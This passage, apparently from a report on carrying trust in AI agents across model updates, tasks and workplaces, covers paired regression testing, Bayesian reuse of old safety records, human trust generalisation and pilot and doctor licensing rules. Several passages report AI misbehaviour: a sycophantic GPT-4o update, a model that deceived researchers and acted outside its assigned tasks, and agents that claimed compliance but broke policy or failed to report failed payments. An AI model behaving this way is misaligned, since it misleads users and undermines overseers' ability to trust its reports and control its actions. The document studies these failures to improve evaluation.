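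Randomness is also a complication, because the old version may answer differently on a second run. When Cacioli compared his repeated runs with single runs for Llama, the single runs missed 42% of the questions whose results had changed, and a quarter of the changes they flagged were noise. He estimates that three runs per question are enough for good reliability. The owner should also run the old version twice and count how often its answers differ, since only differences beyond that rate are due to the update.

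### Newer versions that behaved worse

A comparison can only find changes in what it measures. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users and encouraged even their bad ideas. OpenAI later said that its routine tests had looked good and that users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

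OpenAI did catch a later problem before release. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. The model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and acted outside its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relies on the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release the model because it had not met the company's bar for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). More skill at unsupervised work did not bring better conduct, and an owner would need both before reducing her checks.

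A smaller lapse would be easier to miss. A new version might take fewer improper actions overall but more often fail to mention that a refund had not gone through. An average conduct score would hide this, just as average accuracy hides negative flips.

Asking the new version how it will behave doesn't help much. Before each decision, Kang and colleagues asked the model what it would do if pressured to break a policy. Every model's answer in every run was strong or absolute compliance. Under the standard persona and memory, the models then broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs.

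Replacing one model with another changed the compliance rate by 3.3 points between GLM and Gemma and by 2.5 points between Gemma and DeepSeek, though the 2.5-point change is barely distinguishable from chance. The difference between GLM and DeepSeek was only 0.7 points, and Kang and colleagues conclude that an agent's identity can survive some replacements. However, these rates are averages, and two models with the same average may break the rules in different cases.

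### Carrying evidence from the old version to the new one

A paired comparison works for failures common enough to appear in a few thousand cases. For very rare failures, such as fatal crashes, an assessor may want to combine the old version's clean record with a short trial of the new version. Salako and colleagues show how to do this if she can state how confident she is that the new version is no worse.

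Their example uses figures for a driverless car, where A is the old situation and B is the new one. For an update, A is the old version of the software and B is its replacement. The assessor supplies the following:

- The required limit is one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers.
- The engineering goal is a hundred times safer than that, and she is 90% confident of each version meeting it.
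- She is 95% confident that B is no worse than A.
- Neither version can be better than one death per 10^15 miles, because hardware can always fail.
- A has driven n_A miles without a death, and B has driven n_B.

She has not said anything more about how her beliefs fit together, so conservative Bayesian inference again fills in the rest in the least favourable way, here by dividing her belief among four possibilities.

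| Possibility | Share of belief | Effect of clean miles by A | Effect of clean miles by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions meet the goal | 85% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Both just miss the limit | 5% | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely |
| A is nearly perfect but B just misses the limit | 5% | Almost none | Makes it less likely |
| A is hopeless but B meets the goal | 5% | The first clean mile rules it out | Almost none |

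These shares are consistent with everything she said. A meets the goal in the first and third rows, which add up to 90%, and B does in the first and fourth. B is worse than A only in the third row, which has 5%. After the miles have been driven, her confidence in B is approximately

0.85G / (0.85G + 0.05M + 0.05S)

where G = e^(−ε(n_A + n_B)), M = e^(−p(n_A + n_B)) and S = e^(−p × n_B). Here p is the required limit per mile and ε is the goal. G, M and S are the chances of seeing no deaths under the first, second and third possibilities. The old miles help because they shrink M, but they do nothing to S.

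If the assessor ignored the old version, B would need 75.5 million clean miles for her to be 95% confident. With the old version included, the formula gives these requirements:

| Clean miles by the old version | Clean miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 7.55 billion | 87 million |

The benefit is greatest when the old version has driven about 460 million miles, where the new version needs less than a quarter of the testing it would otherwise need. With a longer record, the requirement rises again, as it did for the car that moved from City A to City B. The rise comes from the belief that a nearly perfect A goes with an inadequate B, which Salako and colleagues expect readers to find unreasonable. They reply that nothing the assessor stated rules it out, and that she should look for evidence that does.

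At the other end of the table, a very short old record is slightly worse than no record. In this worst case, one of the possibilities in which B is good is that A is hopeless, and one clean mile rules that possibility out.

However long A's record is, the claim that B is no worse than A may add nothing. Suppose the assessor is 80% confident in that claim, less than the 90% confidence she already has in each version. That leaves a 20% chance that B is worse than A, so all of her 10% doubt about B could come from the possibility that A is nearly perfect and B just misses the limit. Clean miles by A can't reduce that doubt. B would need at least 87 million miles of its own, even if her confidence in the claim rose from 80% to 85%.

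Somebody therefore has to justify high confidence, and Salako and colleagues give several kinds of reason for it. If engineers add an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system, the new system should fail only where the old one also failed, so confidence can be very high. If they fix known bugs, confidence depends on how often similar fixes have made things worse. If they build a replacement by better methods, it may still turn out unusually bad, even though the process was good.

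For the shop, a stricter payment limit outside the model is like the safety monitor. A new language model is more like the replacement, and negative flips are direct evidence that it fails in some cases the old model handled correctly. An average improvement on a developer's benchmark wouldn't justify 95% confidence that the new model causes no more serious losses on refunds than the old one.

The shop's record is also too short for this method. With the same beliefs and the owner's target of one serious loss in 100,000 refunds, the new version would need about 80,000 clean refunds. Ignoring the old version's 2,000 would reduce that to about 75,000. The formulas also assume that neither version has had a failure of this kind and that failures are independent. Salako and Zhao found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed.

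The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to a new environment, like the car that moved between cities. The only difference is that the assessor's confidence comes from comparing the two places instead of from how engineers made an update.

### Pinning, rerunning, running in parallel and resetting

The simplest response to an update is to refuse it for now by pinning, which means telling the provider to keep supplying one named version. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends recording the model's identifier with every decision, which would let the owner later divide her record by version. But pinning keeps the old version's faults along with its strengths, and providers eventually retire old models. Pinning also does not stop the agent's memory from growing, and it relies on the provider not to alter the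 named version.

When the owner does update, she can rerun the old cases. Her 2,000 results belong to the old version, but the cases are still good tests of the new one. Rerunning them gives the new version's error rate on the shop's real work, so nobody has to choose a discount. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures. The shop would run this set automatically after any change to the model, the instructions, the agent's document search, or the documents. *RADE* adds a second set of fresh, unfamiliar cases, which helps because developers may tune an agent to the fixed set.

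Reruns can also mislead. If a convincing lie led the old version to approve a payment and nobody noticed, the record marks that payment as correct, so a new version that detects the lie will look worse. Reruns work better for decisions based on documents than for conversations, because the new version may ask a question that the original customer never answered.

Running both versions side by side avoids these problems. The old version continues to decide real refunds, while the new one decides the same cases without acting on its decisions. A clerk looks into the disagreements while the customer can still answer questions. But this is slow, since only one refund in 20 is a dispute and collecting 100 new disputes requires about 2,000 refunds.

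Some owners might prefer to keep both versions permanently and send risky cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of cases, using several signals to predict negative flips. The best signal caught 40% of the flips in one test and about 30% in two others, though no signal worked best for every task and update. But the old version also failed on some rerouted cases that the new one would have handled correctly. With the signals that compared the two versions, overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one example, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third.

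The strictest option is to reset the record. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, discard the baseline that its monitors use, and reinstate the agent only after it passes validation again. Agents in the top two tiers get no exceptions. IEC 61508 has a similar rule that only an identical system counts. Regulators have their own rules about which modifications need a new approval. A reset keeps the owner from relying on results that no longer apply, but discarding the old cases along with the results is wasteful. She should also keep the original correspondence. When Goyal and Ray tried to repair inherited notes without the source history, they never regained 90% of the performance of notes the new model had written itself. With the history, they reached that level in 34 of 48 cases in one direction.

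Rerunning the 2,000 refunds, followed by a period of parallel running on disputes, would be enough to judge the everyday errors of the shop's new model. The owner should treat conduct more strictly, because better performance on refunds is little evidence that the model will report a failed payment. She can test that by rerunning all 900 staged trials before it makes its first payment.

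## How people extend trust from one task to the next

An owner who skips the tests after an update, or who has no insurance claims to test the agent on, will rely on her impression of it. Researchers have studied how people form such impressions and how far they extend them to other tasks, which people often do in ways the evidence doesn't support.

### Guessing the next answer from the last one

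People who see a model get one question right or wrong form a view of how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalisation function. To measure it, they showed people a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then revealed how a model had answered a different question and let people revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after predictions across 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

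For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and trained BERT, a small and older language model, to predict which ones would. BERT scored 0.81 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, so people generalise in fairly regular ways. The predicted chance that people would change their estimate was also higher after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%).

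These regular habits can still mislead people. Those who saw a model answer an economics calculation correctly became more confident that it would get a basic sum right, but Llama-2 70B solved the economics problem and got the sum wrong.

A more capable model can even do worse in use, because people guess from its performance on one task how it will do on others. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus gives it only arithmetic questions, which it always gets right. If she sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus, she trusts it with all three subjects. When her questions are evenly divided among them, a third of its answers will be wrong, even though it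 is at least as good as the first model on every question.

To test real models, the researchers scored how well people's estimates matched the answers. For each question,

score = b if the answer is right, or α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

where b is the estimated chance of a right answer and α is how much errors matter. Someone with a given α should rely on the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. After rescaling the average to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at the 50% threshold, 0.569. At the 99% threshold it had the worst, 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

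That last gap is small, and the rescaling removes any advantage GPT-4 gets from making fewer errors, so a user might still meet fewer serious mistakes with GPT-4 than with Alpaca. The estimates of b also came from survey responses simulated by BERT, and all eight models are now old. But at the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt wrong answers. Scores near 0.39 mean that people would have given those answers about a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them.

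### Human ideas of what is easy

A person who can do advanced calculus can almost certainly add. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports laboratory experiments in which people expected AI to find the same tasks easy or hard as humans do. They treated its failures on tasks that are easy for humans, and its successes on tasks that are hard for humans, as highly informative about its overall ability. This distorted their beliefs and could lead to poor decisions about using it. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, potential users lost trust when its answers were less like what they expected from a person, even though the answers being compared were equally uninformative.

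People also judge what a machine can detect by what they can see themselves. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people underestimate a detector's reliability when it misses something in a picture that looks easy. Describing a task as easy can have a similar effect. According to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Papenmeier and colleagues found that people rated a predictive model as less accurate when its errors came on tasks described as "easy" than on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible".

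The owner might lose more confidence in the refund agent if it miscounted the days since a delivery than if it misjudged the broken vase, but misjudging the vase may be better evidence of how it would handle insurance claims. She should still investigate the miscounting, but by finding out how often it happens rather than by asking what it would mean if a clerk had done it.

An agent's manner can also affect how capable it seems. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites findings that people expect human-like interfaces to be better at tasks suited to human intelligence. It also reports that people tend to decide flatly that a language model either can or cannot do something. Everett and colleagues explain that people infer competence from minimal cues, often automatically, and do the same with AI. A well-written letter refusing a refund could therefore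 make the owner more confident in the decision to refuse it. These findings are only indirect evidence that people mistake fluency for skill, because human-likeness involves more than good prose.

### Trust that spreads by resemblance

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) studied how people extend trust after watching a machine work. Their 32 participants saw a household robot either pick up objects or move around a room, and a simulated car either park or drive through junctions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine to do three tasks, watched it succeed twice or fail twice at other tasks, and then rated their trust again.

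People extended trust mainly to similar tasks. After the household demonstrations, their trust in an unseen task differed from their trust in the task they had watched by an average of 0.28 points if both tasks were in the same category, and 1.78 points if they were not. After watching the car succeed, people also extended trust more to easier tasks than to harder ones, with differences of 1.25 and 2.43 points. Distrust after a failure seemed to spread the other way, from easy tasks to hard ones, but that result was uncertain.

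Soh and colleagues built a mathematical model of this. It uses the words describing each task to place the task in an imaginary space, and when the robot succeeds at one task, trust also rises for those nearby. The strength of the link between two tasks is

similarity = e^(−d²)

where d is the distance between them, on a scale that the model learns from people's ratings. Tasks 0.3 apart have a similarity of 0.91, and tasks 2 apart have a similarity of 0.02. Since the distance is the same in both directions, the formula can't explain why success on a hard task raises trust in an easy one more than the reverse. The researchers therefore gave each task a different starting level of trust to reflect how hard people expect it to be. This model and two others that used neural networks predicted trust in unseen tasks better than models that gave the robot a single trust score.

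The distances reflect how alike tasks seem to people, which may not match how closely a machine's skills are related. Refunds and insurance claims both involve damage, receipts and compensation, so they would probably be close together in this space, even if the insurer's rules and software are very different. The experiment was small, and its participants were 24 years old on average and had little to lose if the robot failed. Still, it suggests why an owner might trust a system with insurance claims more than its record on refunds justifies.

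People also carry trust between tasks that have little in common. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI, set to be 30% accurate at grammar checking, 60% at travel planning and 90% at questions about pictures. Participants did ten cases of each task, in varying orders, and saw the correct answer after every case. For every 10 points higher their trust in the AI was at the end of one task, they expected its accuracy to be 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

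Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational response. That seems too strict, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Participants' slowness to correct their expectations is harder to defend, since they changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule required given their stated beliefs. Suppose a manager expects an agent to be right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen it handle ten cases. One error should lower her estimate to 8/11, or about 73%. At half the proper rate, it would fall only to about 76%. Participants' beliefs about accuracy were also the main influence on whether they let the AI answer, so a mistaken first impression could affect many decisions.

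An earlier experiment in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not.

### Blaming other systems for one system's failure

Distrust can spread to systems that had no part in a failure. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people. In one, 205 people read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, others that a person had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations.

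Similar studies found differences of 0.35 in a nationally representative American sample and 0.34 among people with a background in technology. In a further study, people who knew more about AI generalised its failures just as much. The effect seems to arise because people think algorithms are very similar to one another. They rated the similarity of algorithms doing such work at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for human staff.

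This distrust could stop people from claiming money they are entitled to. Longoni and colleagues told 201 people, nearly all parents, that either an algorithm or an employee in Michigan had miscalculated benefits for families. On a scale where 7 meant they were unlikely to apply for the same benefits in their own state, the averages were 3.97 after the algorithm's failure and 2.93 after the employee's.

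Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms probably have little in common, since agencies use different contractors or build their own. This argument applies less to agents that share a language model. If a shop owner learns that another shop's agent invents payment confirmations, and her agent uses the same model, she has good reason to check it. The other agent's failure is much weaker evidence about hers if the two have different models and scaffolds.

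One AI's misconduct can also worsen people's attitudes towards other AIs. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found this in its second experiment, with 684 people, when a named AI acted harmfully. A named human's harmful act did not worsen attitudes towards other humans. The first experiment, which described the agent as a chatbot or personal assistant, found no significant difference between AIs and humans, so the double standard may depend on how the agent is described.

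### Better software and worse teamwork

An update can make people's knowledge of an AI out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who has learned to trust her software's predictions about elderly patients. A new version raises overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but makes errors on elderly patients that she doesn't know to look for.

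The researchers tested this with a game in which online workers judged whether 150 objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also get the right answer without Marvin, but earned nothing for it. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

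Halfway through the experiment, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% for some workers. They did better than workers who had no update, as long as the improved Marvin made no new errors. But when it failed on objects it used to get right, they did worse than workers who had no update, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

The payments show how this can happen. Over 100 objects, a worker who knew exactly where the old Marvin failed would earn $3.20. Suppose the new Marvin fails on only 15 objects, but all of them are among the 80 she has learned to trust. If she doesn't notice, she earns $2.60 from the other 65 and loses $2.40 on the 15, leaving 20 cents. With perfect knowledge of the new version, she would earn $3.40. The result depends on the heavy penalty for accepting wrong advice, so an incompatible update should do less harm where mistakes are less serious. A clerk who has learned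 which refunds she can safely skip is in much the same position as these workers.

### What people do as they gain experience

Field data show that people give agents more freedom over time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 chose it in more than 40%.

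Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. If that is right, users are changing how they oversee the agent, not simply overseeing it less.

Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Users may have carried their trust over from one version to the next. But people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and some may have changed the settings for convenience. Nearly all the work was programming, where users can often test the result.

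Agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models had some human involvement in 87% of their actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many of them, and because experienced users may bring more complex tasks.

Users may approve an agent's action without trusting the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and warns that reviewing them can become a habit. The company made a more autonomous mode the default on several plans after finding that it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Once autonomy is the default, its use is weaker evidence of how much trust an agent has earned.

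Agents that delegate work also have to decide whom to rely on. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) had models rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm for 27 tasks, 100 times per task, and studied the trust revealed by their choices. The inconsistency it found is a reason to require fixed rules when a model chooses its partners. But the paper studied general preferences for humans or algorithms, so it does not establish how an agent would weigh a particular partner's track record.

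### Remedies that researchers have tried

Telling people how systems differ can stop them from generalising too far from one failure. Longoni and colleagues told some participants that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. The expected likelihood of another algorithm failing fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. An agent's owner could similarly publish which model and scaffold it uses, though this should increase concern when another agent with the same model fails.

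Human oversight had a larger effect. When participants learned that a person would make the final decision, their rating fell from 5.39 to 4.30. This may be reasonable, since a person could catch some errors, but it could also be false comfort if that person approves nearly everything.

For updates, Bansal and colleagues changed how developers train the new version:

training penalty = ordinary penalty for errors + λ × extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right

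A larger λ makes the new version preserve more of the old one's correct answers. Without the extra term, the new version of one model for predicting deaths in hospital kept only 40% of them, though it was more accurate overall. With the term, the researchers could preserve more correct answers with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point the loss became clear. A shop that rents its model can't retrain it this way, but it can run a paired comparison and show its clerks the negative flips before they start working with the new version.

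Making people think more deliberately may also help. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* cites work by Do and colleagues in which deliberate thinking gave users a more accurate understanding of what knowledge an AI system used and how it used it. The shop owner could do this in her trial of 100 insurance claims by writing down, before she sees any results, how many errors would make her reject the agent. Otherwise, her good opinion of its refund work may lead her to excuse too many errors.

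## How professional licences set scope and expiry

Licensed professions routinely set the pass mark before the test. They also have rules for how much a good record counts when someone changes aircraft or hospital, or as years pass.

Most licensing systems have the same parts. Applicants must pass an entry test, and the scope of the licence sets what they may do. Newcomers often practise under supervision at first. Currency rules require recent practice, renewal requires a periodic check, and a disciplinary body can restrict or withdraw the licence. Recognition rules determine whether a licence from one place counts in another. The systems for pilots and doctors include all of these parts, but with very different emphasis.

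### A licence that names the aircraft

Under the US pilot rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a candidate who fails any one area of the practical test fails the whole test, so excellent navigation can't make up for poor landings, as it could in an average score. Before trying again, she needs more training and an instructor's endorsement. Some aircraft may be flown by one pilot or two. A candidate who passes in one of these with a copilot's help gets a certificate marked "Second in Command Required", and the mark stays until she passes alone. If a clerk had been catching the refund agent's mistakes, the agent's record would need a similar mark.

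A pilot certificate covers a category of aircraft, such as airplanes, and usually a class, such as single-engine land planes. Large aircraft and all jets also require a type rating, which covers one design, such as the Boeing 737. For smaller differences between aircraft, a pilot needs only a one-time endorsement from an instructor. eCFR's *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* lists several of these differences, including engines of more than 200 horsepower, a wheel under the tail instead of the nose, and night vision goggles.

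The narrowest permission is for aircraft with simplified flight controls, in which automation does much of the work of keeping them under control. A pilot who qualifies in one may fly only that make and model. Flying a second model of the same class requires further training and an endorsement, and flying an ordinary aircraft requires a new practical test. These limits presumably exist because the test shows less about the pilot when software supplies part of the skill. An AI model that has only worked in one scaffold is in a similar position.

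### Permission that lapses

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues pilot certificates with no expiry date, according to eCFR's *Duration of pilot and instructor certificates and privileges*. A certificate stays valid unless the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it, but the right to use it can lapse. The intervals below come from eCFR's *Recent flight experience*, the general pilot rules, and the FAA rules for airlines.

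| What the pilot wants to do | What she needs | How recently |
|---|---|---|
| Carry passengers by day | Three takeoffs and landings in the same category, class and any required type | 90 days |
| Carry passengers at night | Three takeoffs and full-stop landings at night | 90 days |
| Fly on instruments, as in cloud | Six instrument approaches, plus holding and course tracking | 6 months |
| Command any aircraft | A flight review with at least an hour in the air and an hour on the ground, or an equivalent check | 24 months |
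| Command a jet privately | A proficiency check in some jet or multi-pilot aircraft | 12 months |
| | A proficiency check in that type | 24 months |
| Captain an airliner | A proficiency check in that type | 12 months |
| | A further check or a simulator course | 6 months |
| Captain an airliner into a specially difficult airport | A previous visit by either pilot, or study of approved pictures | 12 months |

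Aviation rules treat night, cloud and difficult airports as separate settings, each with its own requirement, even when the pilot and aircraft are the same. The airport requirement no longer applies when the cloud is high enough, because the surrounding mountains are then much less of a hazard.

Requalifying after a lapse gets harder as the stakes rise. A private pilot who hasn't landed for 90 days can regain the right to carry passengers by making three landings without them. If her instrument practice has been out of date for more than six months, she must pass a check before flying on instruments again. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires an airline pilot to make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine.

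Three good landings provide almost no statistical evidence of skill. If p is the chance of botching a landing, setting (1 − p)³ equal to 0.05 gives p = 63%, so three good landings in a row would rule out only a pilot who botches nearly two landings in three. The rule still makes sense because the examiner has already established that the pilot can land, and people forget a practised physical skill slowly. It is less useful for other skills. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well after years of relying on automation. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the usual displays and recognising instrument failures.

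### What earlier experience spares a pilot

A pilot who adds a second type rating normally doesn't have to repeat the written examination, but she must pass a practical test for the new type. Her general knowledge therefore transfers in full, but she has to give new evidence that she can handle the aircraft.

Experience in similar aircraft can also replace testing in the actual aircraft. A candidate for a jet rating may take the entire test in an advanced simulator if she already holds an unrestricted rating in another jet of the same class. Several other kinds of experience qualify, such as 500 hours in the same type. Without any of these, she must perform a few basic tasks in the actual aircraft, including a takeoff and a landing, or accept a restriction that bars her from commanding that type. To remove the restriction, she performs the captain's duties for 25 hours while a fully qualified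 captain watches.

Airline pilots face further requirements. Under FAA (2024) rules, crew who have served on another type in the same broad group may take shorter "transition" training, and a variant of a familiar type may need only training in the differences. But a pilot must build experience separately on each type and in each seat, so time as a copilot doesn't qualify her as a captain. A rule in the Federal Register (1995) added a requirement to fly 100 hours for an airline within 120 days of passing the test on a new airplane, to reinforce newly learned skills.

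In aviation, the designation of "related aircraft" is the closest thing to an explicit discount rate for experience gained in another aircraft. The eCFR defines these as aircraft of the same make that the FAA has found alike enough for training, checks and recent experience in one to count towards another. An airline that wants the credit has to identify the aircraft and propose how many takeoffs and landings its pilots still need. The FAA decides whether to approve the credit and can withdraw it at any time.

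Boeing's 737 MAX shows why the seller shouldn't decide how much credit pilots get for training on an earlier model. The FAA let pilots of the previous 737 fly the MAX under the same type rating after a short computer course, with no simulator session. According to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required simulator training. The two versions of the plane were similar in most respects, but the course didn't cover MCAS, new software that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The FAA then required simulator training before pilots could fly the MAX again.

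### A broad licence and narrow permissions

American doctors get a much broader licence. A state medical board requires a medical degree, a three-step national examination and at least a year of supervised hospital training, though the details vary by state. The licence then covers medicine and surgery in general, so a psychiatrist could legally perform a heart bypass.

Hospitals grant surgeons their own permissions, called clinical privileges, for named procedures or groups of procedures. A surgeon applying for them has to show relevant training, recent cases and references. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, requires a period of closer review for every new privilege, even when the applicant has long experience at another hospital. A colleague might watch the surgeon's first few operations or read through her first set of charts. Privileges must then be renewed,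 usually every two or three years.

A third layer, board certification, shows that a doctor has met a specialty's standards. The law doesn't require it, but many hospitals and insurers do. Certificates in internal medicine used to last for life. Since 1990 the American Board of Internal Medicine has issued them for limited periods, and doctors can now keep theirs by sitting a long examination every ten years or by answering 30 questions each quarter.

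A hospital can therefore learn little from the legal licence about whether a particular doctor should do a particular operation. The licence sets a minimum, and somebody who knows the local conditions makes the finer decision. The weak point in this system is the information that hospitals share. Hospitals must report to a national data bank any restriction of a doctor's privileges that lasts more than 30 days, and must check the data bank when a doctor applies. But the campaign group Public Citizen found in 2009 that almost half of American hospitals had never reported anyone. A hospital can avoid the duty to report by suspending a doctor for 30 days or less, and it has reasons to do so, such as the risk that the doctor will sue. A clean record may therefore reflect the last hospital's reporting practices more than the doctor's performance.

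### Licences that cross borders

A doctor who moves to another state traditionally had to apply for a new licence from the beginning. Since 2017 the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, which more than 40 states have joined, has offered a faster route. The doctor's home state verifies her qualifications once, and the other states she chooses then issue their own full licences without repeating the verification. She must have passed each step of the national examination within three attempts, completed accredited training and obtained specialty certification, and she must have no disciplinary or criminal history. The compact's commission estimates that about 80% of doctors qualify, and the others can still apply through the slower process.

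Under the compact, a revocation in one member state affects a professional's licences in the others faster than an approval does. If her home state revokes her licence, her licences in the other member states are automatically revoked too. If another member state revokes one, the rest suspend theirs for 90 days while they investigate.

The European Union relies on common training standards. Under its 2005 directive on professional qualifications, a doctor's basic training must last at least five years and include 5,500 hours of teaching and practice. Any member state must recognise the qualification without examining her again. For most other professions, where training varies more, the host country compares the courses. If they differ substantially, it may require an aptitude test or up to three years of supervised adaptation. A 2013 reform requires an authority that bans or restricts a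 doctor to alert all the other countries within three days.

Equal training does not guarantee that a doctor knows the local work. In 2008 Daniel Ubani, a German doctor, flew to England for a weekend of out-of-hours visits. On his first shift he gave David Gray, a 70-year-old with kidney pain, 100 milligrams of diamorphine, about ten times the normal dose, and Gray died. Doctors on call in Germany did not use diamorphine, and Ubani said he had confused it with another drug. The UK had recognised his qualification automatically, as European law then required. Another health authority in England had turned him down because he spoke poor English, but the one that accepted him did not know this.

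Since 2011 Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, has also let a hospital that uses remote specialists rely on the privileges they hold at their own hospital. The hospital using them must monitor their work and report any complaints and harmful outcomes to the specialists' hospital. All these systems waive a new examination only where other safeguards exist, usually a shared standard, a check of the original records and a way to report problems. An AI supplier that asks for trust based only on its agent's reputation with another customer offers none of these safeguards.

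### Whether good records travel with people

The rules assume that skill depends partly on where a person works, and surgeons who work at more than one hospital provide good evidence for this. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied 203 heart surgeons who performed 38,577 bypass operations at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals. They compared each surgeon's patient death rates at a hospital with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done there and elsewhere. Death rates fell significantly as surgeons did more recent operations at the same hospital, but more operations at other hospitals brought no significant improvement.

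This result is striking because the surgeon, the procedure and the period are all the same. Huckman and Pisano offer preliminary evidence that familiarity with a hospital's staff and equipment explains it. Some of the association might run the other way, if patients or referring doctors favour the hospital where a surgeon already does well. The finding is also about the benefit of recent practice, not all of a surgeon's skill, and an excellent surgeon at one hospital is still likely to do well at the next.

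A later study, *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 procedures in the ten years after a new technique appeared. Experience with the same procedure improved results more than experience with related ones, but its benefit was also more tied to the hospital where the surgeon had gained it.

Wall Street stock analysts are a cleaner example of changing employer, because those who changed banks usually kept the same industry, clients and even city. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) tracked 1,052 leading analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. It measured performance by an annual magazine poll in which professional investors scored analysts on qualities such as earnings forecasts, written reports and service. Of the people interviewed for the study, 85% thought an analyst's performance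 did not depend on the bank.

It did. In the year after a move, 46% of the analysts did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. The size of the fall depended on what the analyst left behind:

| Kind of move | What happened to performance |
|---|---|
| To a bank with weaker resources | The largest fall |
| To a bank with similar resources | A fall lasting two years |
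| To a bank with better resources | No significant fall |
| Alone | A larger fall than with colleagues |
| With colleagues from the old team | No significant fall |

The last row and the finding about better banks come from *Can They Take It With Them*, the academic version of the research. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch said he spent three days trying to get information his old assistant would have found in under an hour.

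Some of the decline would have happened anyway. The magazine names people as stars after unusually good years, so their next year is likely to be worse wherever they work. Analysts may also leave when they sense trouble coming. Comparing them with analysts who stayed partly accounts for these effects, as does comparing analysts who moved to different banks, though those who move to weaker banks may already be getting worse. Groysberg and colleagues warn against generalising too far from one profession.

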